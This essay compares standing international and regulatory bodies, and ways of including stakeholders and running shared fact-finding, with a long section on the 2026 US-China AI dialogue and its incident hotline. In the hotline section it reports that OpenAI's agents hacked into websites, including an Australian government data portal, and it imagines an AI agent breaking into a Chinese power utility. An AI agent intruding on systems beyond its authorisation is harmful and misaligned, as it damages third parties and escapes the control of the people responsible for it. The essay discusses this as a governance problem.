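The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is a permanent forum with 65 member states. It meets every year and decides everything by consensus, including its programme of work. It completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. In 1996 India blocked the treaty to ban nuclear tests, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The Conference has not completed a treaty since. In 2009 its members agreed on a programme that included talks on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons, but Pakistan then prevented the talks from starting, arguing that such a ban would preserve India's lead in existing stocks.

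The consensus rule can't be the whole explanation, because the Conference had the same rule when it completed the chemical weapons treaty. A majority vote would also have limits. Going around a veto produced a text for the test ban without the consent of the countries that mattered most. The treaty has still not entered into force, because 44 named states have to ratify it first, and several, including India and Pakistan, have not.

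The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body was closer to a court. Governments that lost a trade case could appeal to its seven judges, three of whom heard each appeal. A ruling took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. But any member could block the appointment of a judge. The United States complained that the judges had exceeded their authority, particularly by restricting its duties on underpriced imports, and it refused to approve new ones. By December 2019 too few were left to hear an appeal. A government that loses a case can still appeal, and because no one can hear the appeal, the original ruling can't take effect.

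Governments had almost no practical way to correct an Appellate Body judgment they thought mistaken, because changing or reinterpreting a trade rule required near agreement among more than 150 members. This left the United States few ways to object, even if, as the body's defenders can argue, it mostly disliked losing. The European Union, China and others have since set up a substitute appeals procedure among themselves, but it binds only the countries that join.

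### Four differences in design

The four bodies differ in ways that help to explain their records.

| | Who has to agree | Openness | Technical expertise | Power to revise rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standing Consultative Commission** | Both governments | Private | Advisers in each delegation | Could agree on definitions and procedures |
| **NIH advisory committee** | A majority, then the NIH director | Public | Mostly biologists at first | Recommended changes that the director could adopt |
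| **Conference on Disarmament** | All 65 members | Partly public | Mostly diplomats, with expert groups at times | Could negotiate new treaties |
| **WTO Appellate Body** | The judges on a case, but all WTO members to appoint one | Mostly private hearings, public rulings | Trade lawyers | None |

A veto is a much smaller obstacle between two parties than among 65. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 2% chance of objecting to a proposal and that they decide independently. Two members would both accept it 96% of the time, but all 65 would accept it only about 27% of the time. In practice, governments don't decide independently, and one determined opponent is enough to block a proposal. A body with many members probably needs to let a majority decide procedural matters while leaving each state to accept new obligations for itself. The Appellate Body's rulings were hard to block,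 but that helped little once a single government could stop appointments.

It makes sense for a standing body to keep talks private when the parties mainly need to persuade each other, and to open them when they also need to persuade everyone else. Privacy helped the Soviet and American commissioners protect military secrets and correct mistakes without admitting them. The NIH committee had to persuade the public that biologists were not simply approving their own work, so it needed open meetings and, from the late 1970s, more members from outside science.

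Technical experts can keep working while diplomats are stuck. A group of scientists attached to the Conference on Disarmament and its predecessor spent two decades from 1976 studying how to detect nuclear tests with seismometers, mostly while no test ban was under negotiation. When the talks finally began, much of the groundwork was ready. But experts can't make the political decisions, and more engineers would not have settled the Krasnoyarsk case sooner.

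The power to revise rules seems to matter most for a technology that changes quickly, as the NIH guidelines suggest. But a body that can update a rule can just as easily loosen it under pressure. The NIH committee advised an agency that both funded and regulated the research, and critics were right to see a conflict of interest, even though later evidence supported most of what the committee did.

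### The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have now promised a forum for AI. Officials from both governments discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round of talks before President Biden left office. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026, but they signed nothing, as Stan noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

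China and the United States went further in Washington that September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list, includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet with nearly the same wording, but the fact sheet calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and puts the next exchange "by November". The White House claimed both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording.

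The difference over the name is minor. More importantly, the sentences on AI in both versions do not name an agency to run the dialogue or set a schedule beyond November. A standing body has fixed membership and a continuing mandate, so for now the two governments have announced only a plan for talks and a plan for a hotline.

In a speech on 10 November, covered in Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. Shared testing methods would be useful even without any limits on AI, since two governments that measure danger differently will find it hard to agree on what is dangerous.

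The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the public accounts don't match very well. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the article does not mention the incident channel or military AI. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that nobody had announced what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had already told journalists in Shenzhen that minimal safeguards would be good. When one asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to iDNES.cz's Czech-language report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem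 Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

Bessent gave the most specific account. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he reports an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments have not explained how they would monitor it. They still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, since even an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds is involved in some sense. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which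 is narrower but much clearer.

The incident channel has similar gaps. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff the channel on each side.

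These cases would need different handling. A government that believes the other side stole a model wants to accuse it, while a government that has lost control of its own AI system wants to warn the other side. If the definition is too broad, officials will have to sort through many minor reports. If it is too narrow, they may stay silent about an event that the other side takes for an attack.

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into the network of a Chinese power utility. The scenario is plausible because OpenAI has admitted, according to The Straits Times, that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Chinese officials would want to know within hours whether the break-in was deliberate. American officials might not know either, because the records would be on the company's servers. They would need a way to get those records quickly.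 Giving China the full records might reveal security flaws that the Americans want to keep secret. A bare denial would reveal nothing, but a government that had ordered the attack would issue the same denial. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, also in The Straits Times, considers a hotline a step in the right direction, but he doesn't see how either side would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

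A standing body could help with this, because officials are more likely to be believed if they have dealt with each other for years and their past warnings proved accurate. The United States and the Soviet Union had such an arrangement. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. The hotline carried urgent messages, and from the end of 1972 the Standing Consultative Commission handled the agreement's implementation. A similar agreement on AI would be harder to write, because a break-in by an AI agent is harder to distinguish from ordinary hacking than a nuclear explosion is from other events.

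Standing channels also depend on both sides being willing to use them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended arms control talks to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. A similar quarrel over chips could interrupt the AI dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

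The same two governments have moved faster on trade. Ng, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), reports that their new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November and was about to convene a working group on agriculture. The board's job is to manage tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The AI dialogue has no comparable agreement to administer, so its members have no rules whose meaning or breach they could discuss. This probably explains its slower start better than a lack of goodwill does.

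Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, argues in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the new working-level contacts could make stability between China and the US more durable and institutional. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Both could be right, since a forum can be useful for years before there is a treaty to discuss. But a standing body is mainly useful when the leaders who set it up are no longer in charge, and Trump's assurance to Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" doesn't cover that period.

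The next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump has told Fox News that Xi plans to attend, according to AiF's Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The arrangement announced in September would be much closer to a standing body if the two governments agreed on a list of named officials, a date for the next session and a one-sentence definition of an incident. Neither would have to give up any AI capability to do so.

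## Who takes part: opponents, host communities and the public

The US-China AI dialogue is between two governments, but private companies build the systems and hold most of the records. A company that disliked an agreement could lobby against it, comply slowly or go to court. Inclusion means giving those who could block or undermine a decision a part in making it. That part can take three forms. In a consultation, officials hear people's views but can ignore them. A negotiating seat lets people help write the text, and a veto lets them stop the decision.

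If a committee works by consensus, any member can block agreement on a text, but the government that set up the committee may still be free to write its own.

### Why include opponents, and why not

Supporters of inclusion argue that people accept a rule more readily if they helped to make it, even when they would have preferred a different one. They also argue that those who could block a rule reveal what they need while there is still time to change it. In ordinary American rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments and issues a final rule, and anyone harmed by the rule can usually sue. A company preparing for court has little reason to admit which of its objections it would drop. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, recount the complaint that this procedure led parties to take extreme positions and use information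 defensively.

A seat doesn't guarantee candour, though. A negotiator who admits that she could live with a smaller concession will probably get the smaller one.

The main objection to including more participants is that each new one adds a veto, which leads to weaker rules. Suppose four companies would accept pollution cuts of at most 50%, 40%, 30% and 10%. If all four have to agree, the cut can't exceed 10%. Adding a fifth company could lower that limit but not raise it.

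This reasoning holds when the parties are bargaining over a single number, but often they aren't. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed that a coal-fired power plant near the Grand Canyon cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, averaged over 30 days, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, reports that environmental groups wanted 90%, averaged over three hours. After two months of talks, the groups and the plant's owners settled on 90% averaged over a year, which gave the groups the percentage they wanted while allowing the plant some days of higher emissions.

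People who are left out can still object. Five water and irrigation districts that bought the plant's electricity had not taken part in the talks, and they sued because they expected higher bills. They lost, but not until a year and a half after the EPA had issued the rule.

### Embryo research in Britain

The first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in England in 1978, led to a conflict of values over embryo research. IVF often leaves spare embryos, which scientists wanted to study. People who believe that a human being exists from fertilisation regard destroying an embryo for research as killing.

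In 1982 the British government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and a social worker, and some of them opposed embryo research. In its 1984 report, the committee considered how people ought to treat an embryo, without saying when it becomes a person. The committee recommended allowing research until 14 days after fertilisation, under licence from a new public authority, and making it a crime to go past that limit. The primitive streak, the first sign of the body's head-to-tail axis, appears at around 15 days, and after that an embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock also argued that the limit was practical because everyone can count to 14.

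Three members of the committee rejected all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research. In 1985 the House of Commons gave initial approval, by 238 votes to 66, to a private member's bill that would have banned embryo research. The bill failed only because it ran out of time. Two medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing scheme that followed Warnock's limit. When the government brought in its own bill, it offered Parliament two versions of the key clause, one banning research and one permitting it. In April 1990 MPs chose to permit it by 364 to 193 in a free vote.

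The licensing body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, started work in 1991. By law its chair can't be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and people from those fields must make up less than half of the other members. Opponents of the research had a hearing, some seats on the inquiry and a fair vote, but no veto. They lost on the main question but won some restrictions, since researchers need a licence for each project and can go to prison for breaking the limit. Many still think the research is wrong, but the dispute was resolved by the definition used here, because both sides worked within the procedure for decades without agreeing on the moral status of the embryo.

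Inclusion may not fully explain the British outcome. Scientists campaigned hard between 1985 and 1990, and by then thousands of families had IVF children. The American experience suggests that proposing a 14-day limit was not enough on its own. An advisory board to the US government proposed the same limit in 1979, but the government let the board lapse the next year. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, while no federal law sets a time limit for privately funded work. But abortion divides American politics much more sharply than British politics, so the two countries are not closely comparable.

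For a long time the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory that long. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. The International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer culture from its list of prohibited experiments in 2021. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and the British authority supported the same limit in 2024. Supporters say that organs begin to form in the extra two weeks, when many miscarriages and birth defects originate, and that scientists can study later stages using tissue from terminated pregnancies. Critics reply that a limit means little if it is moved as soon as it restricts research. Their objection has some force, because opponents in 1990 were told that the limit would be firm. But the procedure for setting the limit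 can stay in place even if the number of days changes. Only Parliament can change the British limit, so opponents would get another debate and another vote.

### Nuclear waste in Finland and Nevada

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most experts favour burying it deep underground. The whole country benefits, but the people near the site bear most of the risk. Finland let those people veto a site, while the United States let them object but allowed Congress to override the objection.

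In 1983 the Finnish government set a timetable for choosing a nuclear waste disposal site by 2000 and starting disposal around 2020. Under the Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the government can't give a nuclear facility approval in principle unless the local council is in favour. Finnish companies surveyed the rock at several sites and narrowed the list to four. In 1999 Posiva, a company owned by the nuclear utilities, applied to build at Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors. The council voted in favour by 20 to 7 in January 2000, and Parliament ratified the decision by 159 to 3 in 2001. Digging began in 2004, and Posiva got its construction licence in 2015. It applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021 and began a trial run with dummy fuel in 2024. Meanwhile the government moved the deadline for the regulator's safety review from the end of 2023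 to the end of 2025, so the project fell behind schedule even though the host community had consented.

The American law of 1982 also began with a comparison of sites. By 1986 the Department of Energy had three finalists, in Texas, Washington State and Nevada. In December 1987 Congress ended the comparison and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, whose politicians had much less power in Congress than those of the other two states. Nevada's governor formally objected in 2002, and Congress overrode him within months. The department applied for a licence in 2008. By then a Nevada senator, Harry Reid, led the Senate majority. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, Congress stopped funding the project, and the licensing hearings were suspended in 2011. Regulatory staff finished a largely favourable safety report in 2015, but the more than 200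 objections Nevada raised have never had a full hearing, and no waste has gone to the mountain.

Nevada had no veto in 1987, but it could sue, file objections and wait until one of its senators had enough power to cut off funding. Eurajoki's council could have stopped the Finnish project with one vote, so Posiva had to find a willing council before it spent heavily on digging. A Finnish council can refuse when the government approves a project in principle, but not at the later licensing stages. This limit protects the developer's investment but takes away the hosts' leverage just as they learn more about the site.

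Other differences could explain much of the contrast. Eurajoki's residents knew the nuclear industry as an employer and taxpayer, whereas Nevada has no nuclear power plant and was the site of hundreds of nuclear weapons tests. Who counts as the host also matters a great deal. Officials in Nye County, where Yucca Mountain lies, supported the project, so the county might have accepted it if it had held a veto like Eurajoki's. In England in 2013, two district councils in Cumbria wanted to continue the search for a site there, but the county council voted against it, which ended the search in the area.

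### Negotiated rulemaking in the United States

There is evidence from dozens of decisions on the middle form of inclusion, the negotiating seat. In 1982 Philip Harter, a Washington lawyer, proposed that agencies negotiate a rule with the affected groups before publishing a draft. He recalls in *Negotiated Rulemaking* (1987) that he expected nobody to take the idea seriously. Congress endorsed it in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, and the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes bipartisan support.

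Under the act, an agency sets up a committee of normally no more than 25 people, including at least one from the agency. Meetings are public, and a group the agency has overlooked can apply to join. Consensus means unanimity unless the members unanimously agree on a lower standard. The agency normally publishes the agreed text as its proposal and takes comments on it as it would on any other proposal, but it doesn't have to adopt the text, and courts give the final rule no special deference.

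Harter argued mainly that a rule with the support of the affected interests would have a political legitimacy that other rules arguably lack (quoted in Schuck and Kochevar 2014, *Reg Neg Redux*). He also said that negotiation could save time and money and might reduce lawsuits, though he expected some. The Clinton administration went further, claiming in a review that negotiation had cut the share of EPA rules challenged in court from 80% to 20%.

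Coglianese, a legal scholar then at Harvard, checked the claims about time and lawsuits. By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings. They had issued 35 final rules, abandoned 13 negotiations and left 19 pending. He compared the time taken by the EPA's 12 finished negotiated rules with the times in an earlier study of the agency's more substantial rules. He treated the three EPA rules still pending as if they had been completed at the end of 1996.

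| | 12 finished negotiated rules | With the 3 pending rules | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average time** | 1,013 days | 1,129 days | 1,108 days |
| **Median time** | 777 days | 1,104 days | 872 days |

An earlier claim that negotiation saved eleven months was based on only four rules. Coglianese also measured the time from the public notice of a negotiation, which leaves out the preparation before it and makes the negotiated rules look faster than they were. The slowest negotiated rule, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took almost seven years, and one party walked out.

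He found that the 80% figure for lawsuits came from a rough guess by EPA staff. The real rate was 26% for all the agency's rules from 1987 to 1991, and 35% for significant rules under two major statutes. Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules, or 50%.

Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule independently had a 35% chance of being challenged, six or more challenges would occur about one time in five. If negotiation had cut that chance to 20%, six or more would occur only about one time in fifty. The results are therefore much better evidence against a reduction that large than for the claim that negotiation causes lawsuits.

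Some of the challengers had taken part in the negotiations. An asbestos industry group signed a limited agreement on asbestos in schools and then sued over the rule. Other challengers had not taken part, and it is easier to reach an agreement without the people who would pay for it. Furniture makers, coatings suppliers and environmental groups agreed to list certain chemicals as "of potential concern", and three chemical industry associations that had no seats in the negotiations went to court over the list.

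Harter replied that Coglianese had measured time badly, ignored differences between lawsuits and missed the point, because negotiated rules were better. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) rejected all three criticisms and said that Harter had no credible evidence for the last. Selection is a more serious worry, as in the studies of treaties, because the EPA may have chosen its most contentious rules for negotiation. Coglianese answered that the agency had mostly picked second-tier rules that affected few parties. Schuck and Kochevar still find his samples small and some of his methods questionable, but they concede that nobody has thoroughly refuted him. Their concession carries some weight because Peter Schuck had proposed regulatory bargaining before Harter did.

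The best evidence for Harter's main claim comes from Neil Kerwin and Laura Langbein's interviews with participants in eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rulemakings. According to Freeman and Langbein, people who had negotiated were more satisfied, learned more and rated the rules more highly. They were more satisfied even after allowing for how much their own organisations gained. Two-thirds thought they had substantially affected the outcome. The negotiations didn't seem to give business more influence than it had in conventional rulemaking, but attending cost smaller and poorer groups disproportionately more.

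The interviews may overstate how satisfied participants were. Coglianese points out that only six of the 101 people interviewed about negotiated rules came from the one negotiation in the sample that failed to reach consensus, and that the researchers dropped the farmworker case because they had trouble finding participants. People who have spent months on a text may also talk themselves into liking it. Freeman and Langbein reply that acceptance is valuable whatever its psychological cause. That is fair if the acceptance lasts, but four rules in the sample ended up in court, so groups can evidently be pleased with a negotiation and still sue over a clause they dislike.

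Some also object on principle that a regulator should serve the public, not broker a deal among interest groups. Schuck and Kochevar answer that public comment and court review still apply. These safeguards protect the public only if someone outside the deal has the time and money to use them.

Agencies have largely lost interest in negotiated rulemaking. They set up about seven committees a year in the 1990s, but announced fewer than three a year from late 2007 to early 2013, nearly all because a statute required it. Schuck and Kochevar conclude that the method works best with a moderate number of easily identified parties whose interests clearly conflict. They contrast this with rulemaking under the No Child Left Behind Act, an education law, where negotiators had to represent parents, businesses, migrant children and many others. Four non-profit groups and a parent sued over who was on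 the committee.

### The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union faced a similarly wide range of interests when it regulated AI. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The act left the details to a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with these duties. The duties began in August 2025.

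Drafting started in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. They discussed the text in four working groups, but 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote it. Participants could comment on the text but not veto it, so most of them were only consulted. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. The first draft came out in November with two weeks for comments, a deadline that was easier for organisations with legal departments to meet. Two more drafts followed, and the final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

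AI companies objected to outside testing of their models, to copyright terms that they thought went beyond existing law, and to disclosures that might expose trade secrets. Copyright holders complained that the same terms were too weak to protect their work. Civil society groups protested when the third draft made it optional to assess several risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, quit the process.

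By 1 August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Google signed but warned that the code could slow AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. The big Chinese developers had not signed either.

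Meta's refusal to sign didn't block the code, and the act still requires Meta to show compliance in some other way. Because the code didn't need every developer's consent, the chairs probably found it easier to keep outside testing in the final text, though with exceptions. But the AI companies still had more leverage than the other participants, because the Commission wanted their signatures and each company could threaten not to sign. Copyright holders and campaign groups had no comparable leverage, and the drafting continued after Reporters Without Borders left.

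## Shared fact-finding

A developer and a campaign group could sit in the same working group on the EU code and still bring rival experts on how dangerous a model is. Shared fact-finding is an attempt to avoid this by having the opposing sides agree on an inquiry's questions, methods and experts before anyone knows the results.

Most expert work on disputed technologies isn't shared fact-finding. When Constantin Fahlberg tested saccharin, for example, he was advising his own side. A general assessment of the literature is more neutral, but it summarises research that others did for other purposes, and the opposing sides haven't promised to accept its findings.

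Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, describes a dispute between oceanographers, who wanted to measure global warming by timing sound waves over long distances through the sea, and biologists, who feared that the noise would harm whales. The National Research Council, which advises the American government, studied the question but could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. Nobody had settled beforehand what an inconclusive answer would mean for the experiment. The oceanographers took it as permission to go ahead, and the biologists took it as support for their objection.

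Shared fact-finding can help only when the dispute is at least partly about facts and the result is relevant to the decision. Both sides also have to accept the method before they see the result, because the losing side can nearly always find a flaw in the method afterwards.

Shared fact-finding may not resolve a dispute even when both sides accept the findings. Suppose a regulator would ban a crop if the chance of serious harm were above 1%, while its developer would give it up only if the chance were above 50%. Both could accept a joint study that puts the chance at 10% without changing their positions. To change either position, the study would have to put the chance below 1% or above 50%.

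### When research prolongs a dispute

Sarewitz argues that research often makes political disputes worse, even when the scientists are honest and competent. Research on a complex problem produces so many sound facts that each side can build a respectable case from them. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". More research gives both sides more evidence to use.

Sarewitz thinks removing biased experts doesn't solve the problem, because scientific disciplines have their own concerns. In 2001 Ignacio Chapela and David Quist reported that genes from GM maize had reached native varieties in Mexico, where the government had banned the GM crop. Their strongest critics, scientists who engineered individual plants, dismissed the work because of its laboratory methods. Their supporters mostly studied ecosystems. One of them, Allison Snow, agreed that part of the paper was weak but thought the rest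 was well supported. Sarewitz thinks the two groups could disagree like this without either being corrupt.

Sarewitz also compares such disputes with the American presidential election of 2000, which depended on a few hundred votes in Florida. Courts ended that dispute in 36 days without establishing the true count. A later newspaper recount showed that either candidate could have won, depending on which doubtful ballots one counted. Sarewitz concludes that politics and law can settle disputes that technical inquiry cannot.

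But the Florida case shows why it helps to agree on methods early. If both parties had agreed on a rule for doubtful ballots before the election, the recount would have produced an answer. By the time they needed the rule, each could work out which version would help its candidate. Another reason to agree early is that, as Sarewitz observes, uncertainty tends to grow as the political stakes rise, because more institutions and disciplines start to examine the question.

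Sarewitz's objection is most convincing when people would keep their positions whatever the study found. In many European countries, he reports, most people surveyed said they would not buy GM food even if it were safe, cheaper and better for the environment. The objection is weaker when the question is narrow and the parties already agree on their goals. Sarewitz accepts that new ways of bringing science into decisions may make sense for well-defined problems with a limited set of players, and he wants scientists to help monitor policies that politicians have chosen.

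### Detecting nuclear tests

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether a country could secretly break a ban on nuclear tests. The question was largely factual, and the two governments agreed to let experts study it together. Scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect and identify most explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, because seismometers could not always distinguish earthquakes from explosions.

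The result clearly influenced the decision to negotiate. President Eisenhower proposed talks on a test ban the day after the conference ended, and they began that October.

The agreement on the facts broke down within months. The experts had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, a small American test in Nevada in 1957. The United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958, and American seismologists found that the signals were weaker than the conference had assumed. As a result, far more earthquakes than expected could be mistaken for explosions. When American negotiators presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet side took this as an attempt to back out and refused for months to discuss the data. American scientists then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. A second technical meeting, late in 1959,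 ended with the two sides publishing separate conclusions.

The new data were sound, so the Soviet suspicion was partly unfair. But the conference had left no agreed way to revise its findings, so any correction had to come from one side during the negotiations, and this one favoured the side that presented it. The treaty that the two governments signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

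The scientists who later worked on detection at the Conference on Disarmament had far more time. Their Group of Scientific Experts, which started in 1976, included seismologists from both Cold War blocs. Its mandate was to design a system for exchanging seismic data, but not to judge whether the system would be good enough to verify a treaty. Governments could therefore let their scientists cooperate without conceding anything about a ban.

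The group tested its ideas in three large trials. In 1984 stations in more than thirty countries sent basic measurements, such as the arrival times of tremors, over the network that weather services used. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings. The third trial began in 1995 and ran around the clock, with an experimental data centre near Washington. By then negotiators were drafting the 1996 test-ban treaty, and they based the seismic part of its monitoring network largely on the group's design.

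For most of those twenty years, the group's findings had no decision to influence. This probably made the work easier, even though it seems like a failure of the third premise, because nobody yet knew which governments a particular technical choice would hurt. The scientists could find mistakes by running the network and correct them together, which the 1958 experts had no chance to do. The end of the Cold War did much more than the group's work to make a treaty possible.

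### The ozone assessment panels

The Montreal Protocol requires governments to review its controls on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene fact-finding panels of experts at least a year before each review. One panel assesses the ozone layer, and another assesses the effects of ultraviolet light on health and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel looks for workable replacements for the chemicals.

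The technology panel and its committees include engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals. These engineers have an obvious conflict of interest, but they also know what is possible. If one manufacturer has already switched to another solvent, its competitors will struggle to argue that nobody can. The governments know in advance when the panels will report and that they must then consider whether to change the rules, so there is always a decision for the findings to inform.

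Evidence had changed the industry's position even before these panels existed. In early March 1988, DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, told three US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, a panel of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

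Sarewitz calls ozone the most obvious candidate for a dispute that science settled, but he doesn't fully accept that it was one. One family of chemicals was the main cause of ozone depletion, which made the science easier than in most environmental disputes. Governments were willing to cut CFCs before scientists had answered the main questions, and DuPont had invented alternatives. He thinks science, diplomacy and technology reinforced each other. That seems right, but the panels may still have sped up later cuts by showing that replacements worked.

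The panels had more trouble judging whether alternatives were workable when the question was cost. American strawberry and tomato growers wanted to keep using methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, and argued that the alternatives were too expensive. The technical committee could estimate yields and costs, but it had no scientific way to decide how large a loss farmers should have to accept. In 2004 governments had to hold an extra meeting to agree on the exemptions.

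### GM crops in British fields

The British farm-scale trials of GM crops are close to a model example of shared fact-finding. In the late 1990s, companies wanted to sell beet, maize and oilseed rape that could survive weedkillers that destroy nearly all other plants. Conservationists feared that fields with fewer weeds would leave less food for insects and birds. The industry agreed to delay commercial planting while independent scientists ran a government-funded study. A steering committee that included a member from the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds oversaw the work.

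The researchers split each field in two and chose at random which half would get the GM crop. Farmers grew a conventional variety in the other half and controlled weeds in their usual way. The researchers then counted weeds, seeds, insects and other small animals. They had stated beforehand their hypothesis that the two kinds of management would have the same effect on wildlife, and had calculated that roughly 60 to 70 fields of each crop would usually be enough to detect a difference of 50%. The main trials ran from 2000 to 2002, and the results for the three spring-sown crops came out in October 2003.

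| Crop | GM half compared with conventional half | Government position in March 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| **Beet** | Fewer weeds, weed seeds, bees and butterflies | Opposed |
| **Spring oilseed rape** | Fewer weeds, weed seeds and butterflies | Opposed |
| **Maize** | More weeds and weed seeds, and at times more bees and butterflies | Approved with conditions |

By the end of the season, the weeds in the GM halves of the beet and rape fields weighed less than half as much as those in the conventional halves. The scientists attributed the differences to the weedkillers and when they were sprayed, not to the altered genes. The maize result was harder to interpret because most conventional growers had used atrazine, a strong weedkiller that the European Union was about to withdraw. A reanalysis published in 2004 found that the advantage of GM maize would shrink without atrazine but would probably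 not disappear.

The government largely followed the results. But Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. More than a decade later, British farmers still grew no GM crops commercially, and the dispute continued.

The study was a good test of its own question, but many opponents had other concerns. In a government-sponsored public debate in summer 2003, more than half of the people who filled in a questionnaire said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. They had chosen to take part, so they don't represent the whole population. They answered before the study's results came out, but data on weeds were unlikely to change their minds.

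Some opponents had never accepted the method either. They thought the trials themselves would spread GM pollen, and in 1999 Greenpeace activists tore up part of a maize field in Norfolk. A jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. The steering committee included conservationists who wanted to know about birds and insects, but not the people who objected to GM farming in principle. Including them might have broadened the questions, though some would probably have refused to take part in any trial that planted the crops.

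### The science court

In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed having scientists argue disputes over powerful technologies in front of judges. Each side would appoint a scientist to present its case and question the other side's evidence. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the outcome, and they would publish what they took to be the facts and leave the policy to elected politicians. A presidential advisory group recommended an experiment with the idea in 1976.

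Cross-examination would have exposed weak claims better than rival reports do. But critics doubted that anyone could neatly separate facts from values, since choosing the questions is itself political. They also thought a contest between advocates would exaggerate disagreements among scientists. A side that was already winning had little reason to submit to the court.

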